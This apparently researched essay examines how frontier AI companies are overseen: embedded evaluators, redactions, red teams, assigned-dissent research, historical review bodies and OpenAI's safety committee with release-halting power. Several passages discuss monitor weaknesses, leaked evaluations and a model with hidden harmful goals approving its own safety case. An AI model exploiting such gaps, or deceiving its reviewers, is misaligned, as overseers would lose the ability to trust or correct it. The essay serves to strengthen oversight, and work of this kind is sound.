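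OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the work at OpenAI, said the assessors have deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. Both sides can be right, because assessors seem to have deep access within their assigned subjects but little outside them, whereas an employee can join a discussion about something nobody assigned to her. Mowshowitz thinks the pilot plausibly meets OpenAI's pledge under the White House Accord but not Altman's promise, which seems fair.

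| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Length | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months |
| Scope | Risk assessment in general | Four claims about subversion |
| Interviews | About 15 in the first major assessment | Approved staff; others only after involving OpenAI |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it for nonpublic information | OpenAI may request it for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
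| What the evaluator may disclose about redactions | That they exist and whether findings depend on them | How they affect the conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have announced an outside arbiter for disputes about redactions, or a cooling-off period before an evaluator can take a job at the company. Anthropic has the last word on redactions. Apollo's summary of its terms with OpenAI doesn't cover what happens if Apollo thinks a redaction request is unjustified. A retired judge or a government official with the right clearance could settle such disputes without publishing anything.

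### Measuring how fast Anthropic is moving

METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the best test so far of what embedded evaluators can achieve. It is imperfect because the work ran from 12 August to 29 October, and only the last two weeks came after Anthropic announced the new access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, or about half a year of one person's work in total. METR interviewed Anthropic staff about 15 times and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

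In May, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic's argument about automated research overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research well before it replaced the researchers.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was quite uncertain about this figure and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that this was the judgment of most of the METR staff involved.

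The main measurement came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggested that the gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

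METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration, in which case AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause, but thought that other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers described signs that it might soon.

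### Had the July models crossed the line?

Anthropic also uses a doubling as its early-warning sign for automated research. In the public version of its August Risk Report, the company acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under two, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

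In its review of that section of the report, also published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated from figures in the private version of the report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It also suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

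The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, so Anthropic's answer was a judgment call. A Risk Report that covers a model past this threshold needs an outside review if Anthropic has heavily redacted it. The company's own judgment therefore helped determine whether an outside review was required, though in this case it let METR look anyway.

A reviewer with only the private report could have noticed that the public version sounded more certain. But METR needed the interviews and internal data to make its own estimate, and that estimate gave it a reason to doubt the company's answer apart from the difference in wording.

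Anthropic has since moved closer to METR's view. Its IPO filing, quoted in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), told investors that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra reads METR's findings and Anthropic's policy to mean that the company has already crossed it.

### The missing evidence

Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic redacted most of METR's most informative evidence, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, lists among METR's central conclusions that it saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. This may be the report's most alarming conclusion, and outsiders can't examine the evidence behind it.

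METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. This makes the redactions matter more, because readers have to trust METR's interpretation as well as its account of the facts. Even Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, has not seen the unredacted report. If the few people who did see it share a mistaken assumption, hardly anyone else could notice.

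Anthropic also narrowed the assessment while it was under way. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between improving its models' capabilities and safety work. Anthropic dropped this check before METR had reached any conclusion. The company may have had a good reason, but a company that can cancel part of an assessment can avoid an unwelcome result without redacting anything. METR disclosed the change, so readers at least know that the check was dropped.

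On 27 November Liam Byrne, chair of the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic about the report and the basis for the redactions. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), White broadly accepts METR's conclusions but refuses to give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information because the material could help competitors, the same reason given for the redactions. White concedes that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify, and calls it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

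This is a good reason not to publish the material, but a weaker one for showing it to nobody outside METR, since a few officials could read it in a secure room without helping a competitor. White's letter mentions Anthropic's work with the UK's AI Security Institute, whose staff could understand the evidence and already handle sensitive information about models. Anthropic could let them read the evidence and tell the committee whether they agree with METR.

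### The case against METR

In September, before most of these events, Gyges argued that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it was too small and too close to the company, and had no power over it.

Besides the friendships that METR has disclosed, Gyges points out that METR works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some staff of AI companies. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which are their main product. This access could be worth millions of dollars. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work whose main donors are investors in Anthropic, funded the organisation from which METR grew. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. More recently, METR received $10 million from a programme at the research organisation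 RAND that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving expected the money to reach METR, but admits to having no proof.

METR had about 35 employees, few of whom worked directly on evaluating models, while Anthropic has thousands. Gyges argues that even a completely independent organisation of that size could not keep track of what Anthropic was doing. METR's staff also know that Anthropic can ask them to leave.

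METR does not seem to have answered Gyges point by point, but it has published material that bears on each charge. According to METR's funding update, it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so $10 million from one programme gives a funder limited influence, and METR can afford to hire. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment for the November assessment and used Anthropic's free tokens mostly to analyse data. METR also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. The disclosure is to METR's credit, but it also shows that a company can try to recruit an evaluator during or close to an evaluation, which a cooling-off rule would discourage.

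METR's conduct in November is better evidence of whether it is independent than any list of connections. It published a conclusion about the July models that Anthropic had not reached, told readers that most of its best evidence was missing, and reported the cancelled check. An evaluator that lacked independence would probably have left out at least some of this. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in future by criticising redactions. But it hasn't yet had to tell the public that a model on sale was dangerous, and an evaluator could be candid about redactions but too lenient in judging risk.

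More staff would help with the problem of size only up to a point. Six evaluators can't watch everything that thousands of people do, but they don't need to. They can check a sample, as auditors do, and the possibility of being checked affects even the people who aren't checked. Sampling works best when the company can't choose what the evaluator looks at, so the scope of access matters more than headcount. The supply of qualified people is a tighter limit, since METR's new recruits will probably come from the same small circle of friends and colleagues.

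The charge that METR lacks authority is fair, and METR doesn't claim to have any. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, a statement from well before the current programme, METR described its work with companies as piloting "informal" procedures and said that evaluators needed formal arrangements and commitments on access. Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors does need correcting, but Gyges goes too far in accusing METR of complicity for not correcting it.

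### Bank supervisors

Amodei wrote that embedding has a precedent in banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees, as they do at the largest American banks. The supervisors there have powers that no embedded evaluator has. The law entitles them to see a bank's records, and the bank can't send them home. They can require it to fix a problem by a deadline, and their agencies can fine it, remove its executives or limit its business. In 2018 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, capped Wells Fargo at its existing size after a scandal over fake customer accounts, and it didn't lift the cap until 2025. Gyges overstates the powers a little, since supervisors can refer crimes to prosecutors but can't put bankers in prison themselves.

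Bank supervisors also have clearer standards to enforce than AI evaluators do, such as a required capital ratio. Cotra points out that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Even an evaluator with the power to halt training would have to decide when to do so based on evidence as ambiguous as METR's.

Powers do little good if supervisors are reluctant to use them. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had not done more to prevent it. In his 2009 *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision*, Beim described a culture in which staff deferred to the banks, feared contradicting their superiors, and discussed a problem until everyone agreed on a weaker version of it. One employee told him they had seen supervisors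 start to side with the banks within three weeks. Beim recommended hiring people who would challenge the consensus and encouraging them to speak up.

The New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra in 2011 as one of the specialists it brought in after the financial crisis. As an examiner at Goldman Sachs, she concluded that the bank had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. By her account, her superiors pressed her to change the finding, and the Fed dismissed her in May 2012, after seven months, when she refused. The Fed denied that it dismissed her over her findings, and Goldman said that it did have such a policy. A federal judge dismissed her lawsuit in 2014 because the Fed guidance she had relied on was not a law or regulation, so the court never decided whether Goldman had an adequate policy.

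Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, which ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* reported on in 2014. On one recording, after the examiners had questioned Goldman about a deal with the Spanish bank Santander, a Fed employee worried that they might discourage Goldman from telling them about such things in future. The Fed had a legal right to the information, but its staff still felt they depended on the bank's goodwill. METR has more reason to be tactful, because it has no such right and depends on Anthropic's goodwill for everything it sees. Banking rules also try to keep examiners from being influenced by the prospect of a job at a bank. Senior examiners have to wait a year after leaving before working for a bank they oversaw, and regulators move examiners between banks after a fixed term.

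Embedded evaluators can make a disagreement public more easily than American bank examiners, whose examinations are confidential. Segarra's disagreement became public only because she sued and released her recordings. METR could publish its disagreement with Anthropic about the July models under its own name, though Anthropic permitted it to state only the conclusion and not the evidence. This makes it harder for anyone at the company or the evaluator to bury an unwelcome finding. But a bank supervisor who thought that a bank had plausibly crossed a regulatory limit in July could have required it to respond, whereas METR could only say so in November.

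## Red teams and their independence

A red team is assigned to attack, unlike an outside evaluator, who may end up agreeing with the company. Some red teams attack the model or its safeguards, for example by trying to get dangerous instructions out of it. Others attack the argument that the model is safe, looking for false assumptions and missing evidence. AI companies usually use the term "red teaming" to mean attacks on a model, while intelligence agencies usually use it to mean attacks on an argument.

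### Attacking the model or the argument

If testers get dangerous instructions out of a model, its safeguard has failed, and anyone can repeat the attack to confirm it. A failed attack is harder to interpret, because the safeguard may be strong, or the testers may have been short of time or looking in the wrong place. Someone has to judge what the failure means, and a critic of the safety argument addresses that judgment directly by asking whether the tests justify the conclusion.

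A mistake at Anthropic illustrates the difference. The company runs classifiers, programs meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 these classifiers did not run on the platforms where outside contractors give feedback on the models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

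A red team could have attacked the classifiers throughout those eleven months and truthfully reported that they were hard to beat. The mistake was in the argument of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, which had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk. A critic of that report might have asked whether the classifiers covered every way of reaching the models. Anthropic later searched the exchanges and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it now rates the risk its models posed in February as "low" instead of the original report's "very low", and thinks it more likely that it has other gaps of this kind.

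### Who sets the terms

A company usually decides what its red team may attack, and readers can easily assume that the team covered more than it did. Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), about the model Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April. The original wording made the red team's evidence sound broader than it was, and three days later the company rightly corrected it to make clear that the team had attacked one key component of a monitoring system and not the full system.

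The company also decides how long the team has for testing. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days (Semafor, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, 2025). The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter and reported that the tests had become less thorough and had fewer resources (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some evaluators had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. One current tester thought OpenAI should be getting more cautious as its models improved.

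OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating tests, and that it had balanced speed and thoroughness well. OpenAI could be right about the automated tests and the testers right about their own work, because a computer can run a fixed set of questions overnight, while people looking for a weakness nobody has thought of mostly need time.

How much a failed attack should reassure a company depends on how likely the attack was to succeed if there was something to find. Let p be the probability, before the attack, that a safeguard has a serious flaw, and q the chance that the red team would find such a flaw. If the team finds nothing, the probability of a flaw falls to

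p(1 − q) / (1 − pq)

Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a model has a particular flaw before a red team tests it. A team with several months might have an 80 percent chance of finding the flaw if it exists, and if the team finds nothing, the probability that the model has the flaw falls to about 8 percent. A team with a few days might have only a 20 percent chance of finding it, and if that team finds nothing, the probability falls only to about 26 percent. Either team would tell the executives that it had found nothing, so it should also give them its estimate of how likely it was to find the flaw if it existed, even though that estimate is itself a judgment.

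OpenAI has added safety reviews before internal deployment and public release, and it gave Apollo Research four months for its assessment. But it does not appear to have published a minimum testing period for each new model.

Reviewers can also be short of time earlier in a model's development. Anthropic now reviews models before internal deployment, but Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that this review is much shorter than the later one and consists mostly of discussions among key staff. Most or all of its evidence comes from earlier versions of the model. Mowshowitz is very glad that the review exists, but says the main review should arguably come before widespread internal use, because the danger may be greatest then.

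A red team has limited access if it tests only an earlier version of a model, because it never sees the version that people will use. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had tested earlier versions of its models. OpenAI said these were essentially the same as the versions it released. That may have been correct, but a small amount of further training can change how a model behaves, so someone should check each time whether the two versions behave alike.

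The company also decides who sees a red team's findings. At OpenAI, whoever writes up the test results for the Safety Advisory Group can put a worrying result in the summary or deep in the report, where it is easier to miss. Anthropic requires the internal reviewers' comments to go to the deciding executives along with the Risk Report, which makes it harder for the report's drafters to hide an objection.

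### Anthropic's stress-testing team

The clearest public example of a company red-teaming its own argument is Anthropic's internal review of its 2025 pilot report on sabotage. Bowman and colleagues name the reviewers as Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, of the company's Alignment Stress-Testing team. Hubinger had been writing about the danger of deceptive AI systems since 2019, before Anthropic existed, so he was unlikely to dismiss the subject.

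The team had good access. Anthropic (2025) states that the team could read all the text removed from the public version and was asked whether the removals were appropriate. In a talk, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, the pilot report's lead author said that the team had all the information the report's authors had, checked their facts, and analyzed many of the results itself. The team disputed some of the report's framing but agreed with its conclusion that the risk was very low.

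In response to the internal review and METR's outside review, Bowman and colleagues substantially revised their account of how a model might cause harm, and Anthropic changed how it trains models to make their written reasoning more honest and easier to monitor. Bowman and colleagues rejected some of the reviewers' concerns. They thought more discussion could have resolved some of the disagreements, but chose to publish without waiting for a consensus. This was sensible, because requiring everyone to agree before publication gives a report's writers a reason to wear their critics down.

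The reviewers were still Anthropic employees criticising their colleagues' work, and Anthropic does not appear to have published who sets the team's budget or decides its members' promotions. Publishing the review under their names gives them a reason to be careful, because other researchers can judge them by it. But the models in the report were already in use, and both reviews endorsed its conclusion. The pilot therefore doesn't show what would happen if the team concluded, a week before a launch, that a model was too dangerous to release.

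The internal and outside reviews were also less independent of each other than they look. Both in the pilot and for Opus 4.6, METR had a draft of the internal review while writing its own review. This surely saved time and may have pointed METR to problems it would otherwise have missed, but it makes METR's agreement with the internal team weaker evidence than if METR had reached its view alone. Anthropic could keep most of the benefit of sharing the internal review by giving it to outsiders only after they have written their own first assessment.

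### Claude's review of Anthropic's assessment

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic used one of its own models as an internal critic. The chapter on misalignment, which mainly covers the models Mythos 5 and Model 2, ends its assessment with a section titled "Claude's review of this risk assessment". An instance of Mythos 5 wrote the review, so the model was assessing an argument about its own safety.

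The Next Web reports that Anthropic gave a Claude model access to internal Slack channels, documents and source code, and asked it whether a draft chapter assessing Claude models misrepresented, left out or redacted too much of what the company knew. The review took 24 minutes. It began by disclosing that the reviewer was also a Claude model, and described the chapter as candid and largely faithful.

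The review then criticised one part of the chapter as "more reassuring than the full record supports". That part relied on a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training, but the mechanism had failed repeatedly and some evaluations had leaked into the training data. A model that has seen a test in training may pass it without being safe. The review also objected that Anthropic had completely redacted one of the incidents that revealed most about how well aligned its models were, when it could have published a less specific account.

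Anthropic called the criticisms fair and conceded that the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail with more time, but it published the report without doing so. The review also disclosed that senior people at Anthropic had disagreed over whether to raise the misalignment rating to "low", which an employee might have hesitated to put in a public document.

### Whether a model can be an independent critic

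A model has some advantages as a critic. It can read far more internal material than a person could in 24 minutes, owns no shares, and has no social ties to the people whose work it criticises. Models can also find flaws in arguments that favour their makers. Mowshowitz mentions that a METR staff member attacked Anthropic's monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, though none as severe as those the company already knew about. Mowshowitz at first took this as good news, but Anthropic's own model, Claude Opus, pointed out while editing the commentary that it wasn't so reassuring, and Mowshowitz agreed.

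Anthropic trained the reviewing model, wrote its instructions and chose what it could read. A company can also run such a model as often as it likes and publish only the mildest review. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did this, but readers couldn't tell if it had. Anthropic could rule this out by announcing the instructions and the number of runs in advance, or by letting an outside evaluator run the review.

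A harder problem is that the model's review is least reliable if the model has hidden harmful goals, which the review is supposed to help rule out. Such a model would have good reason to call a reassuring report accurate. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that the model has hidden harmful goals, that a model with such goals would always approve the report, and that a well-behaved model would approve it 90 percent of the time. After an approval, the chance that the model has hidden goals is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.9), or about 2.2 percent, so the approval slightly raises the chance instead of lowering it.

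A model's criticisms are much more useful than its approval because people can check them. Staff can find out whether the data mechanism failed, whatever the model's motives for mentioning it. Companies should therefore investigate a model's objections and give its praise little weight.

Using another developer's model would remove some of these ties. Anthropic could run the review on its own computers with an open-weight model, which anyone can download, without exposing its secrets to a competitor. That model would still make some of the same mistakes as Anthropic's own model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared many models' answers on standard tests. In one set of results, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time.

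*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Fable 5, when judging its own conversations, flagged 78 percent of those that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. Judging a company's whole safety argument is a different task, and nobody seems to have measured how well models do it.

Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the same chapter of the August report in October, and they were much harsher than Claude about whether it could rule out misalignment. But Anthropic had asked Claude whether the chapter matched the company's records, and a chapter can match the records even when they are weak evidence. A company that uses a model as a critic should ask it both whether a report matches the records and whether the records support the report's conclusions.

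### Experiments on assigned dissent

Red teams that attack arguments are a form of assigned dissent, which management researchers have studied since the 1960s, mostly by testing two methods. In devil's advocacy, part of a group proposes a plan and the rest criticises it. In dialectical inquiry, the rest also has to develop a rival plan based on opposite assumptions.

David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared two forms of assigned dissent, devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry, with ordinary consensus in a 1986 laboratory experiment. Small groups of MBA students worked on a business strategy case, and judges rated the quality of each group's recommendations and of the assumptions behind them. Both forms of dissent produced better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions. But members of the consensus groups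 were happier with their group, more willing to keep working with it, and more accepting of its decision.

Assigned dissent seems to work by making better use of what group members already know. *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) compared each group's work with the average quality of what its members produced alone. Groups with assigned dissent did significantly better than their average member, but consensus groups did not.

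Business students may not be much like executives, so *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) repeated the comparison with fast-rising middle managers who did strategic planning, and followed the groups over time. Both forms of assigned dissent again led to better decisions than consensus.

Researchers disagree about which method is better. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. Devil's advocacy led to better assumptions than dialectical inquiry, the reverse of the 1986 result. However, the groups using devil's advocacy took longer to finish their plans. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991), which used a business game with students and experienced managers, found that dialectical inquiry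 led to better long-term positioning than devil's advocacy or consensus. Its participants were also more satisfied with dialectical inquiry, so assigned dissent doesn't always make a group unhappy.

In a 1990 meta-analysis of the earlier experiments, Charles Schwenk compared devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry with the expert approach, in which decision-makers receive a single, unchallenged recommendation. This is fairly close to an executive reading a safety team's report. Devil's advocacy led to better decisions than the expert approach, and the evidence for it was clearer than the evidence for dialectical inquiry. Valacich and Schwenk, who studied groups that met in person or by computer, later summarised past research as showing that both methods led to better decisions than the expert approach.

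### Real and role-played dissent

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has argued that an assigned critic is a poor substitute for someone who really disagrees. Spirituality & Health (2018) describes an experiment in which each participant considered how much compensation to award in a case and saw arguments supposedly from other group members, which the researchers had written in advance. Two of the supposed members agreed with the participant that the compensation should be low. In some groups, another supposed member argued for high compensation, either out of conviction or because the experimenter had asked them to play devil's advocate.

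Person B made the same arguments in both conditions, so only the participant's belief about B's sincerity differed. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had heard a devil's advocate mainly thought of more reasons for their original view, whereas those who had heard authentic dissent thought more broadly.

One possible explanation was that participants didn't know what the devil's advocate really believed. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested this with three kinds of role-player: one known to believe the assigned position, one known to reject it, and one whose real view was unknown. It also measured the number and quality of people's solutions. Authentic dissent did better than all three. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains that people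 can't properly argue with someone who is pretending. A sincere dissenter can help a group even when wrong, because breaking the majority's unanimity frees others to disagree.

These results are consistent with Schwenk's, because Schwenk compared assigned dissent with no dissent. Together they suggest that a devil's advocate is better than no critic, and that a real sceptic is better still. Nemeth's experiments may understate what a red team can do. Because person B's arguments were always the same, the experiments measured how listeners respond to a critic, not how many flaws the critic finds. A red team spends weeks looking for flaws, and a flaw such as a leaked test matters regardless of who reports it.

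Sincerity probably matters more when the red team has no proof, as in most judgment calls. If the team argues that the evidence doesn't justify a rating of "very low", executives can easily dismiss the argument if they think the team is only playing a role. A company can reduce this problem by appointing people who already have doubts. Hubinger had long been concerned about deceptive models, so he was closer to an authentic dissenter than a colleague chosen by lot would have been.

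### Team B

People who sincerely disagree can also be badly wrong. In 1976 the CIA let a group of outsiders challenge its estimates of Soviet military power, which conservative critics thought were too low. A board of outside advisers to President Ford had pressed for a competing analysis. William Colby, the CIA's director, had resisted the idea, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, approved it.

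The exercise had three outside panels. Two dealt with air defence and missile accuracy, and caused little controversy. The third, which people usually mean by "Team B", assessed Soviet strategic aims. Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia at Harvard, led it, and its members and advisers included Paul Nitze and Paul Wolfowitz. They had access to the same secret material as the CIA's analysts.

Team B criticised the analysts for concentrating on weapons they could count and for assuming that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. These criticisms were reasonable, but Team B replaced the analysts' assumptions with its own, which were often worse. It projected that the Soviet Union would have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984. Anne Hessing Cahn, who studied the episode after the government declassified the report, put the real number at 235. Team B also found no evidence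 of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines without sound, but suggested that the Soviets might have deployed one anyway, which meant that a lack of evidence could not count against the threat.

The way Team B's members were chosen made such errors more likely. A Senate committee concluded in 1978 that the panel represented only one segment of expert opinion. The panel's members were independent of the CIA but not of one another, and nobody was assigned to challenge their argument. Accounts of Team B's conclusions also reached the press within months, and opponents of arms control used them in their campaign.

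An internal review in 1989 found that the CIA's official estimates since the mid-1970s had also overstated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its nuclear forces. If the estimates were already too high, a red team that only pushed them upwards was likely to make them worse. An AI company could make the same mistake in either direction by filling its red team with people who all think the danger is exaggerated, or who all think disaster is certain. It would do better to choose critics who disagree with each other, and to record their predictions to find out who was right.

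### Israel's review unit

Israel has kept a permanent unit for this work in response to an intelligence failure in October 1973, when Egypt and Syria attacked it by surprise. Israeli military intelligence had seen the troops gathering but relied on a theory that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft able to strike Israeli airfields, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. After the war, a state commission under the judge Shimon Agranat criticised the analysts' attachment to this theory and recommended that more than one agency assess the danger of war.

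Military intelligence also set up a small review unit nicknamed Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase from the Talmud meaning roughly "the opposite is more likely". Yosef Kuperwasser, who had headed the directorate's research division, described the unit in a 2007 paper for the Brookings Institution. It criticises the analysts' reports and writes papers arguing for other conclusions, including that a sudden change may be coming. Its officers are experienced and respected by the analysts, and their papers go directly to the head of military intelligence and the main decision-makers.

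In principle, this is a better reporting line than most red teams have, because the people whose work the unit criticises cannot keep its papers from those in charge. It also avoids Team B's one-sidedness, since the unit argues against whatever the analysts currently believe, whether they are too worried or not worried enough.

The unit still existed on 7 October 2023, when Hamas attacked from Gaza and again took Israel by surprise. Israeli news media later reported that the head of the unit had warned in the preceding weeks that a serious confrontation might be near. If these reports are right, the unit reached a better conclusion than its colleagues, but its direct access to senior leaders wasn't enough to make them act on its warnings. A single failure doesn't prove the unit useless, particularly as any successes would mostly be secret.

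A permanent devil's advocate is easy to ignore because readers expect it to disagree and may not notice when it is really alarmed. Giving probabilities would help, since a red team that usually puts the chance of serious harm at 2 percent will get more attention when it says 30 percent. The company could also require executives to answer each serious objection in writing before they approve a model, so that ignoring the red team would take some effort and leave a record.

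## Advisory boards and bodies with the power to stop a release

A red team's warning prevents harm only if somebody with authority acts on it, so many organisations set up a standing body to hear such warnings. An advisory board gives advice that the decision-makers can reject, while an oversight body has formal power over the decision, such as the power to approve, delay or veto it.

### From advice to veto

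A company that only takes advice can choose whether to ask a board for its views and can ignore the answer. A company with a duty to consult must ask before it decides, but it can still go against the advice. If the company needs a body's approval, it can't release a model until that body agrees, whereas under a veto it can go ahead unless the body objects.

Requiring a committee's approval for a release has the same result as giving the committee a veto, as long as it is informed about the release. If approval is required, the company has to tell the committee about a new model, because the release can't go ahead until the committee responds. If the committee only has a veto, the release goes ahead unless it objects, which it can't do if it hasn't heard about the model.

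A body with the power to delay can block a release only for a limited time. Some bodies can also elect directors or dismiss the chief executive. That can change every later decision, but it is poorly suited to stopping a single release.

| Body | Power | Who appoints its members | What it learns, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI | Advice | OpenAI | Questions that OpenAI brings to it |
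| Google's 2019 ethics council | Advice | Google | Nothing, because it never met |
| Axon's AI ethics board | Advice, with consultation by custom | Axon | Plans for new products, usually before launch |
| NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel | Advice | NASA's administrator | NASA's programmes, throughout the year |
| FDA advisory committees | Advice, close to consultation for new drugs | The FDA | Trial data and the agency's analysis, before the decision |
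| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Approval in special cases; elects most of the board | The trustees, after Anthropic chose the first ones | Risk Reports, usually after the executives decide, and regular briefings |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Approval, including the power to halt a release | The board of OpenAI's nonprofit | Safety evaluations for major releases |

The internal Safety Advisory Group at OpenAI also belongs near the advice end, since the company's leadership can reject its recommendations.

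### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, soon after the company began training its next frontier model. This advisory committee had 90 days to review the company's safeguards and make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Its original members were four directors, including chief executive Sam Altman, and five of the company's technical leaders, including the heads of preparedness and security. More than half the members were therefore reviewing work that they managed.

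In September 2024 Altman left the committee, and Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of Quora, Paul Nakasone, a retired general, and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's general counsel. Fortune (2024) reported that the committee, which had only made recommendations, would gain the power to delay launches. But OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) gave that power to the committee "along with the full board", which left it unclear whether the committee could act alone.

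The committee's position became stronger in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. A nonprofit, now named the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the change and obtained conditions in return for not opposing it. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the committee belongs to the nonprofit, and a contract must give it "an effective approval right" over what the company does about safety and security. The committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it, so in judgment calls it can act on a doubt without having to show that anyone broke a rule.

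The committee's chair can't be a director of the company, but he may attend all of its board meetings. He receives everything the company regularly shares with its board, plus any additional safety information the board gets. On safety questions, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and not the financial interests of its stockholders. This last rule would be hard to enforce, since a director who wanted to release a model for the money could say that it seemed safe.

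The approval right is easier to enforce than Anthropic's safety policy. OpenAI must warn California's attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority, and both sides agreed to take disputes over the memorandum to a court in San Francisco. Anthropic can rewrite its policy, as it did in February 2026.

### The delays that Kolter described

Kolter testified in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed. He said it had delayed models in many other cases by asking for more data before its final review, and that he had met no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by critics of OpenAI's restructuring, quotes the testimony and calls it encouraging.

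No other body of this kind at a frontier company seems to have publicly acknowledged delaying a release. But Kolter did not say in his testimony which models the committee delayed, for how long, or what worried it. A delay could be a three-day wait for a missing test result or a three-month wait over a dangerous ability. OpenAI's executives may not have pushed back because they respect the committee, or because it has only asked for things that were easy to grant.

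The public learned of the delays only because Musk sued, and other companies still can't tell whether the committee's reasons apply to their own models.

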